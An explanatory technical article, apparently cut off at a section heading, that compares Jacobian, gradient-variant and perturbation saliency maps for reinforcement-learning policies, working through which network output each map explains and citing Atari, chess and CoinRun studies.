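# Gradient, Jacobian and perturbation saliency maps for deep reinforcement-learning policies: where they agree, where they diverge, and which to trust

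## What a saliency map of a pixel-based policy shows

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network receives a description of its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward or a penalty. Over millions of these steps, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. In a video game, the description is the screen image, so the trained network, or policy, maps pixels to actions. Nobody can tell by inspecting its weights which pixels mattered for a given move. Researchers often try to find out with a saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen that scores each pixel or region by its influence on the network's output.

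Different methods of computing a saliency map can produce different maps for the same policy on the same frame. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that there is no ground truth for judging which map is correct. Knowing the network's inputs and outputs helps in understanding how the maps differ.

### The network and its outputs

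Most work on saliency maps for game-playing agents uses Atari 2600 games, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026). Atari screens need some preparation first, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists greyscale conversion, resizing, frame stacking and action repeat. Stacking gives the policy several consecutive frames, often four, as a single input, because one still image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Action repeat applies each chosen action for a few frames before the policy chooses again.

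The image then passes through convolutional layers, which slide small filters across it. Each filter responds wherever its pattern appears. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used a small network of this kind. Its input is one 80 × 80 grey frame. Four convolutional layers with 32 filters each shrink the frame to a 5 × 5 grid, so each cell summarises a large patch of the screen. The result goes into a layer of 256 memory units (an LSTM), which carries over information from earlier frames and so replaces the frame stacking used in other networks. The last layer outputs *n* + 1 numbers, where *n* is the number of available actions, between 3 and 18 in Atari games.

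The first *n* of those numbers are logits, the raw scores of the actions. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The remaining number estimates the state value, which is the reward the agent can expect from now on if it keeps following its policy, with later rewards counting for less. A network with both kinds of output is called an actor-critic, with the logits as the actor and the value estimate as the critic.

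A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each action instead of logits. The Q-value estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In play, the agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the state value, which measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average choice.

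Suppose that a Pong policy has three actions and that, on some frame, the numbers are these:

| Action | Logit | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0.67 | 1.0 | +0.30 |
| Stay | 1 | 0.24 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Down | 0 | 0.09 | −1.0 | −1.70 |

The state value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by the action probabilities: 0.67 × 1.0 + 0.24 × 0.5 − 0.09 × 1.0 = 0.70. An actor-critic would output the logit column and an estimate of the 0.70. A DQN would output only the Q-value column. Since its agent always moves up here, the state value would be 1.0 and the advantage of "up" would be zero.

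In real networks the columns can be far more lopsided. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Q-network on the submarine game Seaquest and found an average gap of roughly 0.04 between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, against an average state value of about 15. Nearly all of each Q-value therefore reflects how good the situation is, while the small differences between Q-values determine the move. A claim about which pixels the output depends on must therefore specify which output.

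### What the map measures

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an input by how strongly a trained policy's output depends on it. That output is a single number or, in some methods, the whole set of logits. The map changes if the frame or the chosen output changes. For a stack of four frames, a derivative-based method produces four layers of scores, one for each frame, so a single picture shows either one layer or several merged together.

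The literature mostly describes these scores as if the agent were looking at things, saying it "attends to" the ball or "focuses on" the paddle. This shorthand is convenient but can mislead. In one Pong example from Greydanus and colleagues, the map is nearly blank over the ball as it approaches the agent's paddle. This shows only that blurring the ball in that frame hardly changes the logits. The researchers take it as a sign that the agent has memorised a deterministic game and barely needs to watch. They may be right, but their method blurs only the current frame, so the agent could still be using the ball's path stored in its memory units from earlier frames.

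### Derivatives and finite changes

A Jacobian map is the simplest kind of gradient map, so the names gradient map, Jacobian map and perturbation map cover two methods, not three. The Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives of several outputs with respect to several inputs. The row for one output is that output's gradient, which has one number for each pixel. A Jacobian map shows that row as an image, usually in absolute value.

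The plain gradient map tends to look like scattered noise, so researchers have built many variants that still start from derivatives. SmoothGrad averages the derivative over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation alters the signal as it passes back through the network, and Grad-CAM stops it partway.

To make a perturbation map, the researcher blurs or covers one region of the image at a time, runs the policy again and records how much the output changes. This requires no derivatives, so the important distinction is between maps that use derivatives, plain or modified, and maps that measure the effect of finite changes to the image.

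Jacobian and perturbation maps measure different things, so they can disagree and both be correct. For example, a logit might stay at 2 as long as the ball is brighter than mid-grey and drop to 0 otherwise. If the ball is white, darkening it very slightly doesn't change the logit, so the derivative is zero and the Jacobian map is blank there. Painting the ball black lowers the logit by 2, so the perturbation map highlights the ball.

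Surveys sort the field in other ways. Beylier and colleagues divide it into gradient methods, perturbation methods and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant. Saulières also has three families, but his third is attention, in which modules inside the network weight parts of the image as it plays. Most attention maps of this kind require a module built into the policy before training, so they are of little help with a finished policy that lacks one. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) lists "object saliency" as a separate type, but it is a perturbation method that masks whole game objects instead of square or round patches.

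### How the methods reached game agents

Both approaches come from image classification. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of a photograph by the derivative of a class score, which takes a single backward pass through the network. They credit a similar technique to earlier work on Bayesian classifiers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) described a forerunner of today's perturbation maps, in which parts of a photograph are covered and the classifier's output is recorded. Wang and colleagues applied the derivative to game agents. Their network had separate streams for state value and advantage. On the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road, the horizon and the score, while the advantage map was faint until a car appeared directly in front. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and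 Mannor (2016) used Jacobian maps to study DQN agents, and argued from them that the networks base their value estimates partly on the pixels of the score display. Greydanus and colleagues introduced the blur-based perturbation map because they found Jacobian maps to be of generally poor quality. Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024, lists 32 works on saliency maps for reinforcement learning, of which 15 use attention modules, 10 use perturbation and 7 use gradients.

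There are several of these methods but few comparisons between them. Saulières counts 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, covering every kind of explanation, and only 55 of them compare their method's explanations with those of another. Beylier and colleagues note that researchers typically compute saliency maps for a few frames from a single trained agent and interpret them by eye.

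### Three things that "trust" can mean

Asking which of two maps to trust can mean any of three questions, and a map can do well on one and badly on the others.

One question is whether the map reflects the network. Saulières, following the wider literature on explainable AI, calls this fidelity. Fidelity concerns only the policy's computation, so if the policy depends on a stray pixel in the corner, a faithful map marks that pixel, even if the result looks odd. Two tests check this directly. The weight-randomisation check replaces the learned weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't have depended much on what the network learned. The insertion curve starts from a fully covered image and reveals the pixels in order of saliency, on the reasoning that a good ranking should restore the output early. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for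 Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares perturbation methods on Atari agents.

Only a study with people can show whether they find a saliency map convincing or useful. Greydanus and colleagues ran one with 31 students, using two Breakout agents trained to copy an expert player. The "overfit" agent was trained with a row of hint pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's move. For the control agent, the same pixels were random. After watching plain video, 15 students said the overfit agent had the more robust strategy and 11 said the control did. After they saw the same clips with saliency maps, 8 chose the overfit agent and 18 chose the control.

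The maps helped the students, at least with this pair of agents. But the experimenters had planted the flaw themselves, and the maps happened to be right about it. Nobody tested whether the students would catch a clear, attractive map that was wrong, and there is little reason to think they would have. The case against Jacobian maps likewise rests more on readability than on accuracy. Greydanus and colleagues mainly object that people struggle to interpret these maps, and they grant that the derivative has a clear mathematical meaning. A speckled map may be an accurate picture of a function that really is that jagged, but the field has tended to treat maps that are hard to read as if they were wrong.

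A claim about strategy, such as "the agent aims at tunnels", goes well beyond the claim that the output depends on certain pixels. In Breakout a player can dig a channel through one side of the brick wall and send the ball up through it to bounce along the top, scoring repeatedly. Greydanus and colleagues saw the far left of the wall become salient and stay so for 70 frames, and concluded that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". This implies that the policy represents a tunnel as a tunnel and steers the ball towards it over many moves, but each map covers only one output on one frame. That output was also the critic's value estimate, which does not choose the actions. A tunnel makes high scores more likely, so a critic could respond to one even if the actor never aims at it.

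Claims of this kind are common but rarely tested. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found that only three of the claims were backed by further experiments. Some would be hard to test at all. For example, Zahavy and colleagues claimed that the Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it's unclear what observation could show that a network had not made this mistake.

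A state intervention can at least test the tunnel claim. The experimenter edits the game itself, lets it redraw the screen, and checks whether the saliency map and the agent's behaviour change as the claim predicts. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel in a new place should attract similar saliency. It did not in a Breakout agent that Atrey and colleagues trained for their own test.

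## Choosing the output to explain

Two maps of the same frame can differ simply because they explain different outputs. A Jacobian map of the critic's value estimate and a blur map of the actor's logits might disagree about every object on the screen, and a researcher would learn nothing about Jacobians or blurring. It makes sense to check first that both maps explain the same output, since this takes a few lines of code and every later comparison depends on it.

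For an actor-critic, the output to explain can be one action's logit, its probability or log-probability, a score that combines all the logits, or the state value. For a DQN, it can be a Q-value or an advantage.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour (how it acts), its predictions (what it estimates will follow) and its outcomes (what actually follows). They criticise earlier work for often leaving unclear which of these it explains. Action probabilities describe behaviour and the critic's state value is a prediction, so a saliency map of either one doesn't explain outcomes. To explain outcomes, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers how much reward an agent collects when it picks its action in one state without knowing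 certain features and follows its usual policy everywhere else. For example, a critic's estimate might depend heavily on the score display even though hiding the display would not reduce the agent's score.

### Value maps and action maps

The two Enduro maps in the previous section come from the dueling network of Wang and colleagues, whose value and advantage streams share convolutional layers. The value map is the Jacobian map of the value stream's output, and the advantage map is the Jacobian map of the advantage stream's output for its highest-scoring action. It makes sense that the value map marked the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage map stayed faint until a car was directly in front, since steering hardly matters when there is no car to hit.

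The network adds its value and advantage streams to get Q-values, so the derivative of a Q-value is the sum of the two streams' derivatives. A Q-value map therefore combines both, and in a game like Seaquest, where Q-values barely differ between actions, the value part may well dominate.

"Advantage" also needs a precise definition before anyone maps it. If it means the Q-value minus the state value, and the agent always takes its best action, that action's advantage is zero on every frame, so its derivative is zero and the Jacobian map is blank. Wang and colleagues' network subtracts the average over all actions instead. In the Pong example from the previous section, the Q-values 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 average 0.17, so "up" gets 0.83, a number that can change with the pixels. The subtraction has to come before the derivative, because adding the same amount to every output of the advantage stream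 doesn't change the Q-values. The raw stream can therefore depend on pixels in ways that don't affect the Q-values.

Greydanus and colleagues found a similar split with blur maps, where the regions that most affected the actor were generally very different from those that most affected the critic. They scored each region for the critic by half the squared change in the state value, and for the actor by a formula that uses all the logits. In Breakout, a trained agent's actor map covered the ball and paddle, while its critic map marked the upper left corner, where the agent digs its tunnel. In Space Invaders, the actor's map marked the next alien to shoot while the critic's map still marked an alien the agent had just destroyed. The critic's map moved to the new target only as the shot was about to land. Greydanus and colleagues draw both maps on the same frame, the actor's in blue and the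 critic's in red, so converting the picture to greyscale merges the two explanations.

These observations all come from people looking at selected Atari frames. Outside Atari, *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) computed separate Jacobian maps of value and policy for a shooting scenario and a health-gathering scenario, and judged that both outputs depended on reasonable parts of the image, such as the area around a monster. Value and action maps can presumably overlap when the same object matters to both, but this needs to be checked for each policy.

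### When all the logits move together

In Greydanus and colleagues' method, the actor's score for a region is half the sum of the squared changes in every logit when that region is blurred. The resulting ranking of regions can have little to do with the agent's choice.

Take the Pong policy again, with logits of 2 for "up", 1 for "stay" and 0 for "down". The agent chooses "up", which has a probability of 0.67. Suppose that blurring each of three regions has these effects:

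| Region blurred | New logits | All-logits score | New probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| B | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| C | (2, 1, 2) | 2.0 | 0.42 |

Region A scores three times as high as region B, but blurring region A changes no action probability. The blur raises every logit by 1, and the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Blurring region B lowers only the logit for "up", the chosen action, which then ties with "stay".

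A simple fix is to subtract the average logit from each logit before and after the blur. Region A's score then falls to zero and region B's falls to 0.33.

If the numbers in the table were Q-values, region A's effect would mean something. When all of a DQN's Q-values rise by 1, the network predicts one more unit of future reward whichever action is taken next, and a value map should show that. But the common level of an actor's logits isn't tied to reward or anything else, because the usual training loss for an actor depends on the logits only through the action probabilities.

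Greydanus and colleagues explain in a footnote that they used logits because these gave sharper maps than the softmax output did. Sharpness makes the maps easier to read, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful to the agent's decision.

### Derivatives before and after the softmax

Gradient maps have the same problem. Write *z* for a logit, *p* for a probability and *x* for one pixel. The derivative of the chosen action's log-probability is the derivative of its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of the derivatives of all the logits:

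∂ log *p*(up)/∂*x* = ∂*z*(up)/∂*x* − Σ *p*(*a*) ∂*z*(*a*)/∂*x*, summed over all actions *a*

Suppose a pixel in region A raises every logit at a rate of 1, and a pixel in region B lowers only the "up" logit at the same rate. For the pixel in A, the derivative of the "up" logit is 1, but the derivative of the log-probability of "up" is 1 − 1 = 0. For the pixel in B, these derivatives are −1 and −1 + 0.67 = −0.33. A Jacobian map of the logit, shown in absolute value, makes both pixels equally bright, while a map of the log-probability leaves the pixel in A black.

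The logit map can also miss pixels that affect an action's probability. A pixel in region C that raises only the "down" logit is black in the "up" logit map. But it makes "up" less likely, and its log-probability derivative is −0.09.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the general result for image classifiers. They point out that two networks could give identical probabilities around an image but very different logit maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this can happen easily, because adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but can change the logit gradients arbitrarily. They call individual logits "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods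 Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied such a change to an actual image classifier, making all its logits depend heavily on one corner of a late layer. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits became badly distorted, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

That network had been deliberately altered, though. Srinivas and Fleuret wonder why logit gradients in ordinary classifiers look orderly when they could be arbitrary, and suggest that logits also carry information about how typical an image is of its class. A normally trained Atari actor may have reasonable logits. This can be checked by measuring how much of each change in the logits is common to all of them.

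The usual argument against probabilities is that they saturate. When a policy is almost certain of its action, changes to any pixel barely affect the probability. Lerma and Lucas generally favour softmax outputs but allow that, because of saturation, logits may work better for Grad-CAM and similar methods.

Saturation matters less for a plain Jacobian map of one frame. The derivative of the probability is *p* times the derivative of the log-probability, so switching between them multiplies every pixel by the same number, and the two maps are identical after the usual rescaling of brightness. Lerma and Lucas's tests are consistent with this, since probability and log-probability gave barely distinguishable Grad-CAM maps on their example image, but visibly different maps with a method that adds up gradients over a series of images in which *p* changes. Saturation is harmful when readers compare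 brightness between frames, or when the policy is so certain that rounding errors dominate the gradient.

A difference between logits avoids both problems. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), a method for image classifiers, subtracts the mean of the other logits, their maximum, or a smooth version of the maximum (the log-sum-exp) from the chosen class's logit. Any shift common to all the logits cancels, and the difference still responds when the probability is close to 1. With the log-sum-exp, the difference is exactly the log-odds of the chosen class, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

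### SARFA: scoring only what is specific to the action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a perturbation score designed around this problem. In its main example, a chess position, White's bishop moves to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. A white knight protects the bishop there, so removing the knight ruins this move in particular, while removing White's queen makes every move worse by about the same amount. Older methods mark White's queen as important because removing it changes the value of the position so much, although it plays no part in the trap.

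SARFA first applies a softmax to the Q-values. The term Δ*p* is the drop in the chosen action's softmax probability when the researcher removes a feature, such as a chess piece or a patch of the screen. Removing the queen hardly changes this probability, so it gets a low score. Puri and colleagues call this focus on the chosen action specificity.

They also want to ignore features that mainly affect other actions, and call this relevance. They take the softmax again over all actions except the chosen one, before and after the removal, and measure how far apart the two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, which is zero when they are identical. The rest of the formula is

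*K* = 1/(1 + *D*) and *S* = 2*K*Δ*p*/(*K* + Δ*p*)

where *S* is the saliency score. It is the harmonic mean of *K* and Δ*p*, so it is low if either of them is low.

With the Pong logits in place of Q-values, region A has Δ*p* = 0 and scores zero. For region B, Δ*p* is 0.24. The relative probabilities of "stay" and "down" don't change, so *D* = 0, *K* = 1 and *S* = 0.39. The appendix of *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* defines *K* as the divergence itself, which would make both *K* and the score zero for region B, even though SARFA should highlight regions like it. This may be a slip in the write-up, but anyone implementing the method should use the original formula.

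Region C tests the relevance term. The probability of "up" falls as far as it does for region B, but only because "down" has become more attractive. The penalty is small in this case, with *D* at 0.46, *K* at 0.68 and *S* at 0.36.

It is also debatable whether region C deserves a penalty. Suppose it contains an enemy below the agent, and hiding the enemy makes "down" look safe. Then the enemy is much of the reason the agent went up. Puri and colleagues similarly treat a black pawn in their chess position as irrelevant because removing it improves a different bishop move. But a player who asks why White didn't choose that other move would want to see the pawn. A log-probability map counts such features in full and SARFA plays them down, so which is better depends on the question being asked.

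If hiding a region makes the chosen action more likely, Δ*p* is negative and the harmonic mean is not meaningful, so such regions need separate treatment. The softmax over a game agent's Q-values also depends on the scale of the rewards. If two actions have Q-values that differ by 0.04, the average gap in Seaquest, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Hiding a region that swaps the two Q-values would reverse the agent's decision but change each probability by only 0.02.

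Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 15 puzzles, each shown either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. These were SARFA, Greydanus and colleagues' method, and a method by Iyer and colleagues that scores the drop in the chosen action's Q-value.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
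| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, but worse with the other two. The paper's text describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than none, but by its own figures they were worse. However, the experiment mostly measured how good a hint each map gives. The maps explained the correct move, so a map that marked the pieces involved in it revealed part of the solution.

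In a further test on 100 puzzles, three experts marked the pieces that mattered for the right move, and Puri and colleagues compared the majority view with each method's scores. SARFA agreed best with the experts. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning it ranked a marked piece above an unmarked one about 92% of the time. The combined formula also did better than Δ*p* or *K* alone. However, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* objects that this measures agreement with human reasoning, not fidelity to the agent. The chess agent in these tests was also Stockfish 10, a program that searches ahead using hand-built evaluation rules, so the results are weak evidence about neural networks that play from pixels.

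The Atari evidence for SARFA's focus on actions is more limited but more direct. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* reports that, for its DQN agents, none of the SARFA maps inspected marked the score display, while every other method tested regularly did. Wang and colleagues' value map also marked the score. One would expect these results if the display affects the network's estimate of future reward but not its choice of move.

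### Matching the outputs before comparing maps

Researchers should state the exact number that each map explains, and compare two maps only if that number is the same. Both maps must explain the same action on the same frame, use outputs taken both before the softmax or both after it, and subtract the same baseline. The action should be the one the agent chose on the original frame, even if blurring the frame changes its choice.

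The log-probability of the chosen action is a sensible default for explaining an actor-critic's move. The Jacobian map then shows the absolute derivative of that log-probability, and the perturbation map shows the absolute change in it. For a DQN, the chosen action's Q-value minus the mean Q-value serves the same purpose. The difference between two actions' logits or Q-values more directly explains why the agent preferred one to the other. The state value is the right output only for questions about expected reward.

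The all-logits score isn't based on a single output, so the matching gradient map adds up the squared derivatives of all the logits at each pixel. Differentiating the score itself doesn't work because the score is a squared change, and its derivative at the original image is zero. A researcher who subtracts the average logit for one map has to do so for the other.

Published maps often can't be matched in this way, because the text or caption doesn't name the output. The researcher then has to recompute the map from the policy or leave it out of the comparison.

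## Computing gradient maps: the Jacobian and its variants

One backward pass through the network produces a Jacobian map. Its variants repeat the pass, change it, or combine its result with something else.

### One Jacobian map, step by step

The researcher first runs the policy on the frame, or stack of frames, exactly as in play, and the software stores every unit's output. If the policy has memory units, the researcher also feeds in their contents from earlier frames and holds them fixed, so the map covers only the current input. The researcher then picks one number, *s*, to explain, such as the log-probability of the chosen action.

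Next comes the backward pass. Starting from *s*, the software applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer to find how fast *s* changes with each unit's output and, in the end, with each pixel. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. On the way back, a ReLU with a positive output passes the derivative on unchanged, and a ReLU at 0 blocks it. Training uses the same kind of pass to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay as they are. The score of the pixel in row *i* and column *j* is

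*M*(*i*, *j*) = |∂*s*/∂*x*(*i*, *j*)|

Simonyan and colleagues justify this score by treating the network as a linear function near the given image. In a linear function, the derivative with respect to each pixel is a fixed weight, and the size of that weight measures how much the pixel matters. For colour images, they keep the largest absolute derivative among the colour channels.

One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all 6,400 pixels of an 80 × 80 frame, whereas perturbing the pixels one at a time would take 6,400 extra forward passes. Each further output needs its own backward pass, so the full Jacobian of an actor-critic with 18 actions takes 19 backward passes, one for each logit and one for the state value. A log-probability depends on every logit but is a single number, so it needs only one backward pass.

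The absolute value discards the sign, which is sometimes worth keeping. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel raises *s*. If the object there is darker than its background, a positive derivative suggests that the object lowers *s*. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, where objects may be lighter or darker than their surroundings, but that the sign was informative for handwritten digits that are always white. Atari objects mostly keep their colours, so a signed map can be readable if the reader knows which objects are brighter than the background.

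A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest and would leave everything else black when the map is displayed, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. On an 80 × 80 frame, the cap gives the top 64 pixels the same brightness. A Pong ball and paddle together cover fewer than 64 pixels, so the cap can hide which of them matters more.

For a video, the researcher can scale each frame's map separately or use one scale throughout. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, tried both and found that separate scaling made the maps flicker. Separate scaling also stretches a frame's map to full brightness even when no pixel in that frame matters much.

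### Speckled maps and blank maps

The usual complaint about Jacobian maps is that they look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues tracked one pixel's derivative between two images that people could not tell apart, and found that the derivative fluctuated sharply. They suspect that much of the speckle comes from such small-scale fluctuations, which reveal little about what the network uses. But they acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to its decision.

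Rosynski and colleagues compared six gradient methods on DQN-type and actor-critic agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. They judged the maps by eye and called a method stable if its highlights appeared on most frames of a video. They found the plain gradient maps noisy for all their agents and poorly suited to debugging, but the maps still contained some information. One Seaquest agent stayed at a fixed depth and shot left and right, and its critic's gradient was strong on fish near that depth and almost absent elsewhere.

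A blank map can have several causes. For agents trained with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, Rosynski and colleagues could see the actor's gradients only after multiplying them by 250. A saturated softmax probability can make maps this faint.

Another agent, still in development, had derivatives of exactly zero. Rosynski and colleagues computed maps layer by layer and traced the fault to bidirectional recurrent layers that were not learning. The agent began to learn properly once they replaced these with LSTM layers.

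A researcher with a blank map should print the largest raw derivative. If it is tiny but not zero, rescaling will make the map visible. If it is exactly zero, either the output is flat at this frame or something in the network blocks the gradient.

A speckled map may still be useful when no person has to read it. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents on recorded experience without rewards, to prepare them for later tasks. During training, they differentiate a value estimate with respect to the pixels, keep the highest-ranked pixels and mask the rest. The image encoder then learns partly by predicting the agent's actions and the next frame's encoding from these masked images.

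Sun and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on 16 simulated control tasks. On one task, adding only the new encoder training to an older method brought its value estimates closer to the rewards the agent collected. But these results don't show that the maps are faithful, because a mask that kept the moving body and hid the background would presumably help even if it reflected the network's computation poorly.

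### A one-pixel example for comparing the variants

An example small enough to work out by hand shows how the variants differ. Suppose a ball fills one pixel, with brightness *x* from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A logit *z* rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the ball brightens from black to mid-grey, and stays at 2 from there to white. Two small networks could compute this:

Network A: *z* = 4 ReLU(*x*) − 4 ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

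Network B: *z* = 2 − ReLU(2 − 4*x*)

They give the same logit at every brightness. The methods score the ball as follows:

| Map of the logit | White ball (*x* = 1) | Dark grey ball (*x* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 15% noise | under 0.01 | 3.6 |
| Integrated gradients from black | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from mid-grey | 0 | −1 |
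| Guided backpropagation, network A | 4 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation, network B | 0 | 0 |

### Gradient times input

This variant multiplies each derivative by the pixel's brightness, *x* · ∂*s*/∂*x*. In a linear function, the product of weight and input is exactly what the input adds to the total. The map therefore estimates how much each pixel contributes to the output, while the Jacobian map measures only how sensitive the output is to that pixel. The multiplication takes almost no extra computation and usually makes the map sharper. However, Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of that sharpness may come from the image itself, because a sharp edge in the frame produces a sharp edge in the map.

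This method always gives zero saliency to a pixel whose input value is 0, which is a serious problem in games with black backgrounds. The Breakout tunnel, for example, consists of black pixels, so if the network receives black as 0, the tunnel gets no saliency even if the critic depends on it heavily.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad addresses speckle by averaging the derivative over *n* noisy copies of the frame:

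*M* = (1/*n*) Σ ∂*s*(*x* + *ε*)/∂*x*

Each copy has its own random noise *ε*, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that setting σ to between 10% and 20% of the brightness range worked well on photographs, and that the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. A map therefore takes about 50 forward and backward passes. It is better to average the signed derivatives before taking the absolute value, so that positive and negative fluctuations cancel instead of adding up.

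With enough copies, the result is the derivative of a smoothed version of the output. Smoothing removes fluctuations smaller than the noise, but the derivative stays near zero where the output is flat over a range much wider than the noise. In the one-pixel example, 15% noise almost never darkens the white ball below mid-grey, so the ball's score stays close to zero.

The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that these out-of-range values add noise to the map, and puts the share of this added noise at up to about 12.6% in an image-classification experiment. The problem should be worse in games with black backgrounds. A black pixel is at the bottom of the range, so about half of its noisy copies have negative brightness, which the policy never received as input in training. Clipping the copies to the valid range prevents this but makes black areas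 slightly brighter on average.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients for cases where an input clearly matters but the derivative at the given image is zero. The researcher chooses a baseline image *x*′, often a black one, and fades from it to the real frame in small steps. The score averages the derivative over the steps and multiplies it by the pixel's total change in brightness:

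IG(*i*) = (*x*(*i*) − *x*′(*i*)) × ∫ ∂*s*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*(*i*) dα, for α from 0 to 1

For the white ball and a black baseline, the derivative is 4 over the first half of the fade and 0 over the second. The average derivative is 2 and the brightness changes by 1, so the score is 2.

The pixel scores add up to *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′), a property called completeness, which researchers can use to check the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and recommend adding steps if it is further off. In the one-pixel example, completeness also makes the score equal to the effect of painting the ball black, but with many pixels only the total has to equal *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′).

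Completeness doesn't settle how to divide the total among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole result to the smaller input. A related method that averages over different orders of changing the inputs assigns half to each. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that replacing the straight fade with another path preserves completeness but generally changes the scores.

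The method's main weakness is that its scores depend on the baseline. The white ball scores 2 from a black baseline and 0 from a mid-grey one, because the logit is the same for mid-grey and white. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. A black image meets both conditions for many photograph classifiers but may meet neither for a game policy. The training data never included an all-black screen, so the network's logits for one could take any value. Pixels that match the baseline also score zero, so a black baseline again hides the Breakout tunnel. Repeating the map with a black frame, a noise image and an average game frame shows how much it depends on the baseline.

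Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) started from a hidden layer in *Understanding RL Vision*, so they needed no baseline image. Their agent plays CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new layout for every level. The agent's state value estimates the chance of reaching the coin at the end, with later success counting for less. They treated this value as a function *F* of the outputs *a* of the third of five convolutional layers, and scaled those outputs up from zero in ten steps. The scores add up to the state value minus *F*(0). Since *F*(0) was about as large as the average state value, the maps show what makes the current frame better or worse than average.

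The maps were mostly easy to interpret, with coins raising the value and enemies lowering it, but some signs were odd. One buzzsaw had positive and negative scores at neighbouring positions. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations in the game cause this. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. To raise the value by 2% there, a network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for coins and subtract 1% for walls. A negative score on a wall therefore does not necessarily mean that walls predict failure.

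Hilton and colleagues also tested their interpretation by editing the network. They grouped the layer's filters into features such as "buzzsaw" and "enemy moving left", then changed the weights so that later layers no longer received one of them. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. This result supports their interpretation much better than a convincing picture would. But when the buzzsaws themselves were invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the feature, and therefore the maps, missed.

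These results may not carry over to Atari. An Atari agent sees much the same screens in every episode, which is closer to training on 100 fixed levels than on 100,000. In experiments by Hilton and colleagues, two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, against 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The paper describes these ratings as subjective and noisy.

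### Guided backpropagation

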